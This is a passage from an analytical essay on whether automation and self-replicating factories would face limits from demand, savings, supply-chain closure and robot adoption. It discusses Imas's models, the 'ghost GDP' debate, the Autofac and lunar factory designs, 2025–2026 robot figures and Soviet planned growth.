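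Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, turns the parable into a model. Wages make up 60 per cent of income at first. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. On average, people therefore spend 62 cents of an extra dollar, and they also buy 38 units of goods regardless of income. Total output is whatever people buy:

$$Y = \frac{38}{1 - 0.62} = 100 .$$

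Automation then cuts the wage share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. The average amount spent from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Because people are close to having enough, lower prices raise the fixed part of their purchases only from 38 to 40. Output becomes $40/(1 - 0.235)$, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

The result is very sensitive to how strongly people respond to lower prices. With the same spending habits, output falls below its original level if the wage share drops below the threshold in the table.

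| Rise in fixed purchases | Wage share below which output falls |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent, as in the example | 57 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 6 per cent |
| More than about 110 per cent | Output never falls |

Imas argues that the economy would shrink only if the wage share collapsed. That is true if lower prices at least double these purchases, but in the example a drop in the share from 60 to 56 per cent would be enough. So the example depends at least as much on satiation as on lost wages. If people bought a little over twice as much when goods became cheap, output would grow even if workers earned nothing.

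#### What happens to the owners' savings

In this simple version, money that owners don't spend disappears from the economy. Imas acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and then adds investment. Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall until firms find it worthwhile to borrow the savings and invest them. But rates can't go far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If even a zero rate attracts too little investment, output falls until people are too poor to save so much, which happens at about 37.

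To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent. Imas considers this unrealistic unless firms have many more profitable projects, yet Binder calls that share "arguably conservative" for an automated economy. Both describe the same savings, but Binder expects owners to turn them into factories, while Imas's model shows what would happen if nobody ordered the factories.

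Investment could fill the gap for a while, but it also adds capacity. Imas assumes a capital stock of three years' output, or 300. If the original investment of 15 just replaced what wore out, investment of 50 would enlarge the stock by 35, or almost 12 per cent, in the first year. Someone would have to buy the extra output in the second year, and still more in the third. Owners could keep buying from one another, as Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, until some of them lost confidence.

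One of Imas's readers objected that wages would not vanish, because someone has to make the coconut harvesters. Self-replicating factories would remove those wages too, because machines would make both the harvesters and the machines that build them. Demand for harvesters would still exist, but the money would go to the factories' owners.

Imas doubts that advanced AI will shrink the economy. For that to happen, people would have to want little more at any price, nearly all work would have to disappear, owners would have to leave their savings unused, and governments would have to do nothing. In *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting interview, he adds that the economy would be getting extremely rich, which would make the problem easier to fix than an ordinary financial crisis. A government could tax owners or issue money, then give the money to everyone else. He prefers a public investment fund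 that, like Alaska's Permanent Fund, pays each citizen a dividend. People could not sell their shares in the fund.

#### Too little saving instead of too little spending

A shortage of savings could also stop an industrial explosion. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Programmers write software that lasts longer and longer, until the accumulated code competes with the people who write new code. The programmers' wages fall, so they save less, which leaves less to invest in machines.

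In one simulation where people save little of their wages, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off.

This is almost the reverse of the island's problem, because Benzell's economy needs more saving rather than more spending. The result also depends on young workers supplying the savings. If a few owners receive most of the income and have more than they can consume, as in Imas's model, a shortage of savings seems unlikely.

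### "Ghost GDP" and its critics

A version of the island story reached Wall Street in February 2026, when Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, published an essay with Alap Shah, written as a memo from June 2028. The preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, American shares have fallen by 38 per cent and unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Companies replace office workers with AI, spend the savings on more AI, and then replace more workers. Former high earners default on their mortgages. Output keeps rising, but the income goes to the owners of computers and little of it is spent in shops. Citrini calls this output "ghost GDP".

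Whether total spending falls depends on what companies do with the wages they save. Suppose a firm stops paying \$100 to a worker who spent \$90 of it. If the firm buys \$100 of computing power instead, total spending rises by \$10, and demand moves from groceries to chips and power stations. If it buys only \$30 of computing power and pays the other \$70 to shareholders who spend a fifth of it, total spending falls from \$90 to \$44. The firms Citrini describes invest heavily in AI, which works against the slump it describes.

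Economists raised several objections to the scenario. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht objects that GDP is an accounting identity. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income, so output can't appear in the accounts without anyone receiving it. He is right about that, but the identity also holds in a slump. In Imas's example, income equals output at 52 as well as at 100, so we can't use the identity to predict how much the factories will produce.

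Lichtenberg reports a better objection from Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. The scenario requires wages to collapse and owners to leave their profits idle. In practice, owners spend profits, reinvest them or pay tax on them, and cheaper goods let everyone buy more. Flight also cites an 11 per cent rise in job postings for software engineers over the year to early 2026, and points out that heavy use of AI would drive up the price of computing until people became cheaper for some tasks. These are reasons to expect a slower change, but they have little bearing on an economy in which machines already do all the work and build their own computers.

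The economist Brad DeLong, quoted by Josh Barro, called the scenario "a conjuring trick, not an argument". Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* makes the more measured argument that AI probably won't crash the economy and that governments know what to do if it does. That assumes governments would act. Owners of automated industry might resist a tax large enough to replace most wages, so the remedy is harder politically than economically.

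In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) defines ghost GDP as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages, a definition that survives Albrecht's criticism. If output grows by 5 per cent and wages by 1 per cent, ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. Chen adds that the highest-earning fifth of Americans account for around 59 per cent of consumer spending, and that many of them do office work that AI could take over early. If they lost their salaries, consumer spending would fall by a larger proportion than employment.

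Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. Firms adopt AI faster when sales fall short of what they expected, which lowers wages and sales further, while new kinds of work have the opposite effect. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the wage share falls to zero. But the feedback lasts only as long as sales keep falling short of what firms expect, so it would fade once they learned to expect weak demand. The formula in Chen's short proof of the threshold also has the wrong sign. Taken literally, it implies that replacing workers faster would make the wage share more stable. The mechanism is plausible, but the threshold deserves little confidence.

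British history offers a partial test of whether growth can continue when workers gain little. During the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg reports that Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, cited it in Citrini's favour. It supports the fear that workers could miss out for decades, but it is evidence against a collapse because British industry kept growing throughout. British mills also sold much of their cloth abroad, so Luxemburg could also have cited the period in support of her argument.

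### What people did when goods became cheaper

The models leave open how much people would want. James Bessen studied American textiles, steel and cars in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), using up to two centuries of data. In each industry, employment rose for decades before it fell, even though machines steadily reduced the labour needed for each yard, tonne or vehicle.

Bessen's explanation is that demand was elastic at first and inelastic later. If output per worker rises by a factor $a$ and the price falls in proportion, customers buy $a^{\varepsilon}$ times as much, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity. The industry then needs $a^{\varepsilon - 1}$ times as many workers. When output per worker quadruples, employment also quadruples if the elasticity is 2, but halves if it is 0.5. When cloth was expensive, many people owned a single set of clothes, so price cuts raised sales a lot.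 Once most people had full wardrobes, further cuts raised sales much less.

Markets became saturated in this sense long before people stopped buying more, since even inelastic demand grows as prices fall. Imports also reduced American employment in all three industries, so falling employment is only a rough sign of weak demand. Still, the pattern is good evidence that demand for a single product becomes less responsive to price as the product gets cheap.

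Artificial light is the most extreme case. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000 lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. The average person used 6,500 times as much light and had 15 times as much income. Spending on light per person had therefore roughly doubled at most, and its share of income had fallen to about a seventh of its 1800 level.

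Imas uses the history of lighting to argue for satiation. The price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, he writes, and people obviously didn't buy 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that consumption rose more like 13,000-fold. Either that figure or Fouquet and Pearson's amounts to 12 or 13 doublings, enough for an automated industry to double every year for more than a decade. But the increase in lighting took two centuries, which gave people time to invent street lighting, night shifts and floodlit stadiums. Nobody knows whether they could find new uses for things twenty times faster.

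People's wants in general have proved harder to satisfy than their wants for cloth or light. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He was right about production. Working hours did fall, but a full-time job in most rich countries still takes 35 to 40 hours a week or more. Lichtenberg reports Citadel's view that Keynes underestimated how much human wants could grow, since people moved on to better goods and to services nobody had imagined.

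The forecast is strong evidence against general satiation at about the level of wealth rich countries have now, but weaker evidence about what people would do with 64 times as much. Working hours are also an imperfect measure of wants. Employers often offer only full-time jobs, and many people work long hours to pay for housing in places where land is scarce, and factories cannot make that land cheaper.

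Keynes thought people could satisfy the needs that don't depend on what others have, but that the desire to be superior to others might have no limit. Imas agrees, citing his research with Kristóf Madarász on people who value a good more because others can't have it. He therefore doubts that the rich would ever stop spending, and gives the example of a player who pays a fortune for a video game item that nobody else can own.

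That example shows how spending could keep growing, but it doesn't show that factories would, since a unique virtual sword takes almost no steel. Much of what people want as they get richer also requires little material. According to the US national accounts, goods fell from about three-fifths of consumer spending around 1950 to about a third now, partly because they became cheaper relative to services. People might always find more to pay for without creating a reason to keep doubling the number of machines.

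Other desires would use enormous amounts of material. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts who interviewed Imas, suspects that a very rich humanity would want to explore the universe or build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. A few owners with such ambitions could keep industry growing after everyone else had enough. We can't estimate this kind of demand from sales of cloth, cars and light bulbs.

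### Needs without the money to meet them

General satiation is not a serious obstacle to growth in the early years. Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would require output to rise more than tenfold, which Binder estimates would take an automated economy about a decade. But most of the people who would gain live in countries that could not pay for it.

A national fund of the kind Imas proposes would not reach people in poorer countries, because it would pay only its own country's residents, as Alaska's fund pays only Alaskans. Poorer countries now earn foreign money largely by selling labour-intensive goods, minerals and farm produce. Automated factories elsewhere would undercut the labour-intensive goods, but growing industry would need more minerals, so countries with good deposits could do very well. The others would have to borrow, receive aid or acquire automated factories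 themselves.

By Kalecki's reasoning about exports, poor countries could absorb a surplus of houses, tractors and power stations only if the factory owners lent them the money or gave the goods away. A country whose workers could no longer compete with machines might have little to offer lenders except land, minerals or a share in whatever it built. If it borrowed to build automated factories, they could produce enough to repay the loan, but they would also end its need for the lender's goods.

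## Does it pay to make a factory copy itself?

An owner with more customers than it can serve could order machines from the firms that make them best, as manufacturers do now, instead of building a factory that copies itself. With self-replication, the owner wouldn't have to rely on suppliers that can't keep up or pay people to set up each new plant. But it would have to make thousands of parts that other firms already make well and cheaply. Most of these parts are manageable, but a few, such as chips, bearings, precision tools and special alloys, depend on whole industries.

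### Why the last parts cost the most

Suppose a factory uses 100,000 ball bearings a year. The smallest efficient bearing plant costs \$20 million a year to run and can make 10 million bearings, which works out to \$2 each. If the factory ran such a plant only for itself, each bearing would cost \$200. If a supplier charges \$2.50, buying is cheaper until the factory needs 8 million bearings a year, 80 times as many as it uses now.

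Closure therefore gets cheaper as a system grows. A factory that doubled every year would have a use for its own bearing plant after a little over six years, while one that stayed small never would. The growing factory would need a foundry much sooner, because machines contain so much cast metal, and a chip plant much later. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, calls a modern chip plant arguably the most complex thing humanity has built and notes that it draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Many of those inputs also have a minimum efficient plant size.

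Raw materials follow the same pattern. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory on the Moon would have to process for each kilogram of machinery it made. For element $n$, the amount in kilograms is

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n} ,$$

where $O_n$ is the element's share of the machinery, $I_n$ its share of the soil, and $E_n$ the fraction that processing recovers. If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the highest $R_n$ determines how much it has to dig.

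Suppose a metal makes up a thousandth of the machinery but only one part in 100,000 of the soil. If the factory recovers 93 per cent of the metal, as Freitas and Zachary assume, it has to process 108 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. If no other element requires more than 10 kilograms, importing this metal cuts the digging by nine-tenths and lowers closure by only a tenth of a percentage point.

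Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil a factory would need per kilogram of machinery for three lists of ingredients. For full closure, a lunar factory designed to use only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms, a typical mix of 28 materials that Americans use needed 1,631, and the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90 per cent closure. They concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

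### How far 95 per cent closure goes

An owner who buys the hardest parts accepts a limit on growth. Suppose a factory makes 95 per cent of the value of its own machinery and buys the other 5 per cent. If its suppliers can deliver \$50 million of parts a year, the most machinery it can build in a year, in millions of dollars, is

$$\frac{\text{outside supply}}{1 - \text{closure}} = \frac{50}{0.05} = 1{,}000 .$$

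Each dollar of outside supply supports \$20 of output. A factory that starts out building \$50 million of machinery a year can therefore grow 20-fold, which takes a little over four years if it doubles every year. After that, it can grow only as fast as its suppliers do.

| Closure, by value | Output per dollar of outside supply | Doublings before supply runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | \$2 | 1 |
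| 90 per cent | \$10 | 3.3 |
| 95 per cent | \$20 | 4.3 |
| 99 per cent | \$100 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 per cent | \$1,000 | 10 |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent closure adds 2.3 doublings, or a fivefold increase. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how quickly the owner wants to grow. Suppliers that expanded by 30 per cent a year would allow the same increase in about six years. An owner trying to double every year couldn't wait that long and might pay heavily for its own bearing and tool plants, while one whose orders grow by 5 per cent a year would never be held back by its suppliers.

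The formula also treats all bought parts as interchangeable. If bearings are plentiful but chips are scarce, chips alone set the limit, however small their share of the cost.

### A lunar factory and a machine shop in a box

The best-known design for a self-replicating factory came from a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath edited its proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Freitas and Zachary describe a 100-ton seed, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. On the Moon, it would unfold into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would strip-mine the soil around it. The factory would separate the minerals, dissolve them in acid to extract the metals, cast and laser-cut parts, and assemble them into more factory.

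Freitas and Zachary assumed, as trial values, that the seed would take a year to set up and would then make 100 tons of its own components each year. They found that the factory couldn't be much smaller, because some equipment can't be scaled down below a certain size. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and the design already used two of 1.25 tons each. The design was rough enough that their estimate of the power required ranged from 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts.

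If all the machines worked together on one copy at a time, the first copy would take a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, and so on. Freitas and Zachary calculated that output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, roughly what all human industry produced at the time. This assumes that nothing is imported from Earth. If 5 per cent of the mass were imported, a factory of that size would need 200 million tons a year from Earth, equivalent to about eight million Apollo missions.

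The Autofac, which an American engineer proposed in 2024, is much smaller and relies on outside parts from the start. It is a 50-kilogram metal box, one metre on each side, containing robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. An AI model in a distant data centre would run it. The owner would put in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, which the box would use to build another box. By weight, 92 per cent of what it needs is steel, 6 per cent is lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent is everything else.

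The designer estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build the contents of a machine shop. Machines a fifth of the size finish the same job five times sooner. Working around the clock saves another factor of four, and the robot's clumsiness costs a factor of two, so the time to make a copy is

$$1 \text{ year} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 0.1 \text{ years},$$

or about five weeks. One box would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. The designer imagines them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build wind turbines and smelt steel from local rock.

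Each new box would still need about a kilogram of electronics, wire, insulation, tungsten and other supplies from outside. A billion boxes would need a million tonnes of these supplies, and demand would grow a thousandfold each year. The designer hopes that high volume will make them cheap, but the factories that produce them would have to multiply just as fast, and they can't copy themselves in five weeks.

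Measuring closure by weight hides this problem. Suppose a finished Autofac is worth \$5,000 and its kilogram of outside parts costs \$1,000. Closure is 98 per cent by weight but only 80 per cent by value, so each dollar of outside parts supports \$5 of output instead of \$50.

One critic thought that a self-copying box with bought-in electronics was already technically feasible but could not compete on cost. Factories use carbide cutting tools and plastic casings because they are cheaper overall than steel ones, and a machine limited to steel gives up those savings. The designer replied that simplifying the machine was meant to make it copy itself faster, and that its products only had to be worth more than its inputs. That is a good answer for an owner who needs an enormous amount of machinery quickly, but not for one competing for ordinary orders, because a conventional machine shop with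 better tools could charge less.

### Can a factory ever make the last one per cent?

Others doubt that a compact system could reach full closure at all. Szabo (1994) argues in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* that trying to make the last 1 per cent of parts might add more missing parts than it removes. He was writing about molecule-sized machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, but the argument applies to factories too. As Freitas and Zachary showed, the list of missing parts ends only if making each one adds, on average, fewer than one new missing part. That condition may hold easily for shafts and brackets but fail for chips, because a machine that prints circuits needs lenses, lasers and ultrapure chemicals that nothing else in the factory uses.

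Szabo also suspects that generality reduces speed. Bacteria reproduce quickly but depend on other organisms for their food, while lichens, perhaps the simplest self-sufficient replicators, grow slowly. He likewise expects that very fast machines would make only a narrow class of products and could not copy themselves. A factory of general-purpose machines could make more of its own parts, but a specialised plant would make any single product faster.

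Szabo gave two reasons why this might not matter. Owners might accept slower, more flexible machines because "the trillionth widget will not bring in very much revenue". And software might design far more complex systems than engineers can, by searching huge numbers of combinations for one that can make all its own parts. He still worried that a tiny replicator built from a few kinds of atoms might have no workable design. That worry doesn't apply to a system as large as the world economy, which already makes every kind of machine it uses.

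Marinko, who has spent a career in metallurgy and process engineering, raises a more practical objection in writing about space probes that would land on an asteroid and build copies of themselves. The missing few per cent, he says, are the hardest parts to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Wire insulation, for example, is nearly always plastic, which comes from a petrochemical industry. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining that must itself be made in a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop for raw asteroid material at the level of actual industrial processes.

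Marinko attributes the figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure to the 1980 NASA study, but that study took it from earlier work on space factories that were not meant to replicate. The figure is therefore even weaker evidence for replication than he suggests.

Readers answered some of Marinko's points. Several noted that carbon compounds are common in asteroids, and one said that methane made from carbon and water could be used to make plastics. Another thought glass would insulate well enough at low voltages. One reader said a friend who had researched metalworking in space thought the furnace problem could be solved in a decade or two, but the same reader called semiconductor manufacturing by far the biggest hurdle. Marinko had also asked for a detailed plan of even one metal-making process. One reader saw no difficulty in drawing up such a plan but did not provide one.

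*Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, a paper from Carleton University in Canada, proposes that 3D printing in plastic, metal, glass and ceramic could serve as a universal method of construction, using only lunar materials. This could greatly shorten the list of machines a seed needs. It would help less with chips, whose features are much finer than ordinary printers can produce.

Much of Marinko's case applies only in space. Factories on Earth can use water, air and gravity to separate ores, and existing furnaces can make the linings for new ones. His point about the last few per cent still holds for anyone who wants a small, self-sufficient seed on Earth, because they would have to reproduce chip and petrochemical industries whose products they could already buy.

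### Why the Moon favours closure and the Earth favours trade

Whether to make a part or buy it also depends on the cost of delivery. Suppose shipping costs \$10,000 a kilogram to the Moon and 10 cents a kilogram between factories on Earth. The per-kilogram prices below are invented, but they show how the choice changes.

| Part | Price from a specialist on Earth | Cost if a small factory makes it | Cost delivered to the Moon |
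|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | \$1 | \$100 | \$10,001 |
| Bearing | \$20 | \$4,000 | \$10,020 |
| Chip | \$50,000 | \$5 million | \$60,000 |

A small factory on Earth should buy its beams, bearings and chips. On the Moon, it should make its own beams and bearings, even though they cost 100 or 200 times as much as a specialist on Earth would charge. It should still import chips, because they are so valuable for their weight that shipping them by rocket adds only a fifth to their price. Distance is therefore a good reason for high closure but a weak reason for complete closure. Freitas and Zachary likewise advise importing the last 5 or 10 per cent.

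Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University studied a similar lunar factory in 2002. According to Freitas and Merkle, he also started from the premise that launching massive equipment is impractical. He expected self-replicating factories to make the Moon "an industrial dynamo".

A government on Earth could be in a similar position if a blockade or export ban cut it off from suppliers. It would then have reason to pay far more for parts made at home, and it might want to build those industries before a crisis. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) already attributes increasing relocation in manufacturing to related causes: the need for more resilient supply chains, and recent trade and industrial policy. A large country would be filling gaps in an industry that already makes most of its own machines, which is easier than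 shrinking an entire industry into a seed.

### Buying one robot at a time

The world economy can already copy its machines, but it still needs one outside supply, human labour. The earlier formula applies to labour as well, and gives the twentyfold growth that Binder expects if machines can do all but one task in twenty.

Firms can reduce the need for people without planning a self-replicating factory. Suppose a robot costs \$60,000 to install and saves \$25,000 a year in wages after upkeep. It pays for itself in 2.4 years, so the firm buys it. If the price falls to \$30,000, a robot that saves only \$12,500 a year pays for itself just as quickly. A bearing plant, a mine, a trucking company and a chip plant might each buy robots for this reason. Some of the robots would work in factories that make robots or their parts, which would lower the price further.

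If this continued long enough, the supply chain would need very few people, and industry as a whole could replicate itself. Nobody would have decided to build such a system, and it might be hard to say what year it began. Thousands of firms would own it, and each would still buy most of what it needs from the others.

This route doesn't require growing demand. A firm whose sales are flat can still save money by replacing a worker with a cheaper machine, and weak demand might even push firms to cut costs. So even if firms build only what they can sell, industry could gain the ability to replicate itself quickly while owners have no wish to use it. Weak demand would still slow the process, because firms that aren't expanding replace their equipment gradually and robot makers with few orders have less to spend on better designs.

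The Autofac's designer accepts that humanoid robots may well succeed first, by starting in existing factories and gradually taking over the work of building more robots. But the last human tasks could prove as hard to automate as the last parts are to make. An engineer who commented on the Autofac described a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate its machining completely. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without human help, but some still needed frequent attention.

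### Robots in factories in late 2026

Installing industrial robots, most of them arms that weld, lift or assemble, is the part of this process that is clearly under way. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. The number in use rose 9 per cent to 5 million. China installed 354,000, or 59 per cent of that year's installations, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200.

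The federation forecasts that installations will grow about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate they would take ten years to double, so the industry expects much slower growth than the yearly doubling in the growth models.

Chinese official figures are hard to reconcile with this. Fronda's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, a Polish report, cites figures from China's statistics office showing that the country produced more than 635,000 industrial robots from January to July 2026, nearly as many as the federation expects the whole world to install all year. Exports can't explain this, because the federation's forecast covers installations worldwide. The Chinese office probably uses a broader definition. Its figures show that output in July was 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, so Chinese production seems to be growing much faster than the federation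 expects world installations to grow.

Robots are no longer very expensive. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at \$16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, when factories installed about 542,000 robots, the average robot cost roughly \$31,000, close to what Binder assumed for a robot body. But his robot could do any manual job, while most of today's can do only the few tasks engineers have set them up for.

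Factory workers still greatly outnumber industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has 1,066, or about one for every nine. Outside the factory, sales of professional service robots rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

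#### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots could matter more for closure because they are meant to do work that firms now leave to people. So far, few are in use. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics said that many of these did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutes or companies collecting data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing only single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers in their plants.

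One of the better-documented trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, Figure 02, a humanoid made by the American company Figure AI, helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. The trial shows that a humanoid can do useful work on a real production line for months, but not that the robot cost less than a worker or a conventional robot arm doing the same job.

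The plans are much larger than the sales:

| | Latest count | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed worldwide | Over 600,000 in 2025 | 806,000 in 2029 (industry forecast) |
| Humanoids sold worldwide | About 7,000 in 2025 | 1.2 million in 2030 (Bank of America forecast) |
| UBTECH's Liuzhou plant | Opened in September 2026 | 10,000 a year (design capacity) |
| Tesla's Fremont line | No figure published | 1 million a year (company target) |

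Tesla told shareholders on 21 October 2026 that it had begun making its Optimus humanoid on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It did not say how many it had built or give a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would match the world's 2025 humanoid sales every two and a half days. In January, Yeniçağ's *20 bin dolarlık gelecek* reported a target cost of \$20,000 to \$30,000 per robot at full production.

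Tesla's first robots will go to its Optimus Academy. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* says that 10,000 to 20,000 of them will practise tasks there to produce training data, and that Tesla plans to start delivering robots to other companies at the end of 2027. Tesla is therefore spending ahead of sales in the hope that later robots will pay for themselves, rather than requiring each robot to do so from the start.

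#### Plants where robots make robots

Robots have helped make robots for decades. Fanuc announced in 1980 that its new plant would need only 100 supervisory staff in its first year, according to Freitas and Zachary. It planned to quadruple output within five years with 200 staff, less than a tenth of what an ordinary plant that size would employ. Another Japanese firm, Yaskawa, uses its robots to assemble robots, as a photograph on the federation's press page shows.

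Robots at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant load and carry, and company officials say that robots with 3D cameras and touch sensors also pick up and install small components, according to Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*. But MixNews notes that UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the plant needs many fewer people than an ordinary one.

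UBTECH may also have more capacity than customers. At the end of 2025 it could already make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, according to Fronda, while the world was buying about 7,000. Khaama Press reports that analysts doubt the market can absorb another 10,000 a year soon, because most buyers are still running pilot projects.

Tesla's closure problem is in the supply of parts. Infobae reports that Tesla considers its Optimus robot the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because there is no supply chain for humanoid robots. Tesla makes more of its own parts than most carmakers, but in September it approved three outside firms, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce components for the robot. According to Teslarati, much of the current engineering effort on Optimus goes into its hands. The robot would need good hands to take over the assembly work that people still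 do.

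## What happened when capacity was built ahead of demand

Tesla and UBTECH are preparing to make many more humanoid robots than customers buy today. Governments and firms have built capacity ahead of demand before, on a much larger scale. Soviet planners did it for decades, the United States did it for about five years around the Second World War, and Chinese manufacturers and American technology companies have done it in the 2020s.

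### Soviet industry after 1928

Soviet leaders wanted heavy industry because they expected to fight richer countries, and consumers had little say over what the factories made. In 1928, the year the first five-year plan began, an engineer at the state planning agency named Grigory Feldman published a mathematical model of how such an economy could grow. Few economists knew of the model until the American economist Evsey Domar rediscovered it in 1957. His account brought it to the attention of both Western and Soviet economists, according to *Domar, the West and Russian economics*.

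The model has two sectors, one that makes machines and one that makes consumer goods. In the version given in *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019), a machine can't move to the other sector once it is in place, and both sectors can always find workers. The planners' main decision is what share of new machines, $\gamma$, should go to the sector that makes machines. If each unit of yearly output needs $v$ units of machinery, and nothing wears out, the yearly output of machines is

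$$I_t = I_0 e^{\gamma t/v} ,$$

and consumption rises at the yearly rate $(1-\gamma)I_t/v$. If every new machine went into making machines, their output would grow at $1/v$ a year, which is the von Neumann growth rate for a single good before wear.

Suppose an economy initially makes 10 units of machinery and 90 units of consumer goods a year, and $v$ is 2.5. The table shows how consumption changes with the planners' choice.

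| Share of new machines used to make machines | Consumption after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 110 | 133 | 190 |
| 23 per cent | 110 | 141 | 267 |
| 70 per cent | 103 | 156 | 1,245 |

Going from 7 to 23 per cent makes consumers only slightly worse off, even in the first five years. At 70 per cent, they are worse off than at 7 per cent for more than seven years, and then far better off. Consumption never falls in the model, because the factories that make consumer goods keep running. The state orders the extra machines, so they don't depend on demand from anyone else.

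Feldman recognised that the Soviet Union couldn't grow at full speed from the start. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, he urged policymakers to use existing equipment more effectively until the machine-making sector had grown relative to the rest of the economy. Binder's transition figures for the United States reflect the same problem, since an economy that makes few machines needs time before it can make many.

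#### What the strategy achieved

The first two rows of the table use real Soviet shares. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, estimates that about 7 per cent of producer goods (machinery and materials for industry) were used to make more producer goods in the 1920s, and 23 per cent in the mid-1930s. Household consumption was about four-fifths of national spending in 1913 and a little over half in 1940. Most of the rest went to the state and to new plant.

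Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, used a model with 50 equations to work out which Soviet policies mattered. He began with an economy in which investment followed the old pattern and employers hired only workers whose output was worth at least their wages, then added the policies one by one.

| Policies in the simulation | GDP in 1939 (1928 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Old investment pattern, hiring for profit | 120 |
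| 23 per cent of producer goods reinvested in that sector | 144 |
| Output targets, with the state covering factories' losses | 173 |
| Collective farms | 181 |
| Actual GDP | 172 |

Reinvestment raised GDP by 21 per cent, and output targets raised it by another 20 per cent. The second gain came from employing people who would otherwise have had little work in the countryside. A private firm wouldn't have hired them, because their wages would have exceeded the value of what they added to its output, but the country still gained that output. A self-replicating factory could not repeat this gain, because it wouldn't need these workers.

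Peasants and urban workers paid for much of the investment. The state bought grain cheaply, sold food at much higher prices, and used the difference to build factories. Allen finds that consumption per head nevertheless rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, mostly because people moved from villages to cities, where they consumed more. Real wages fell in most urban jobs. A famine in 1932–33 killed more than five million people, which Allen blames on how the state distributed food rather than on an absolute shortage. He estimates from simulations that forcing peasants onto collective farms, the most brutal part of the programme, added only 5 per cent to GDP.

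Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, accept that growth was fast and put the rise in GDP per person at 80 per cent over 12 years, more than Allen's figures imply. Electricity output grew 9-fold. Machine-tool output grew 20-fold, which means it doubled about every 2.8 years.

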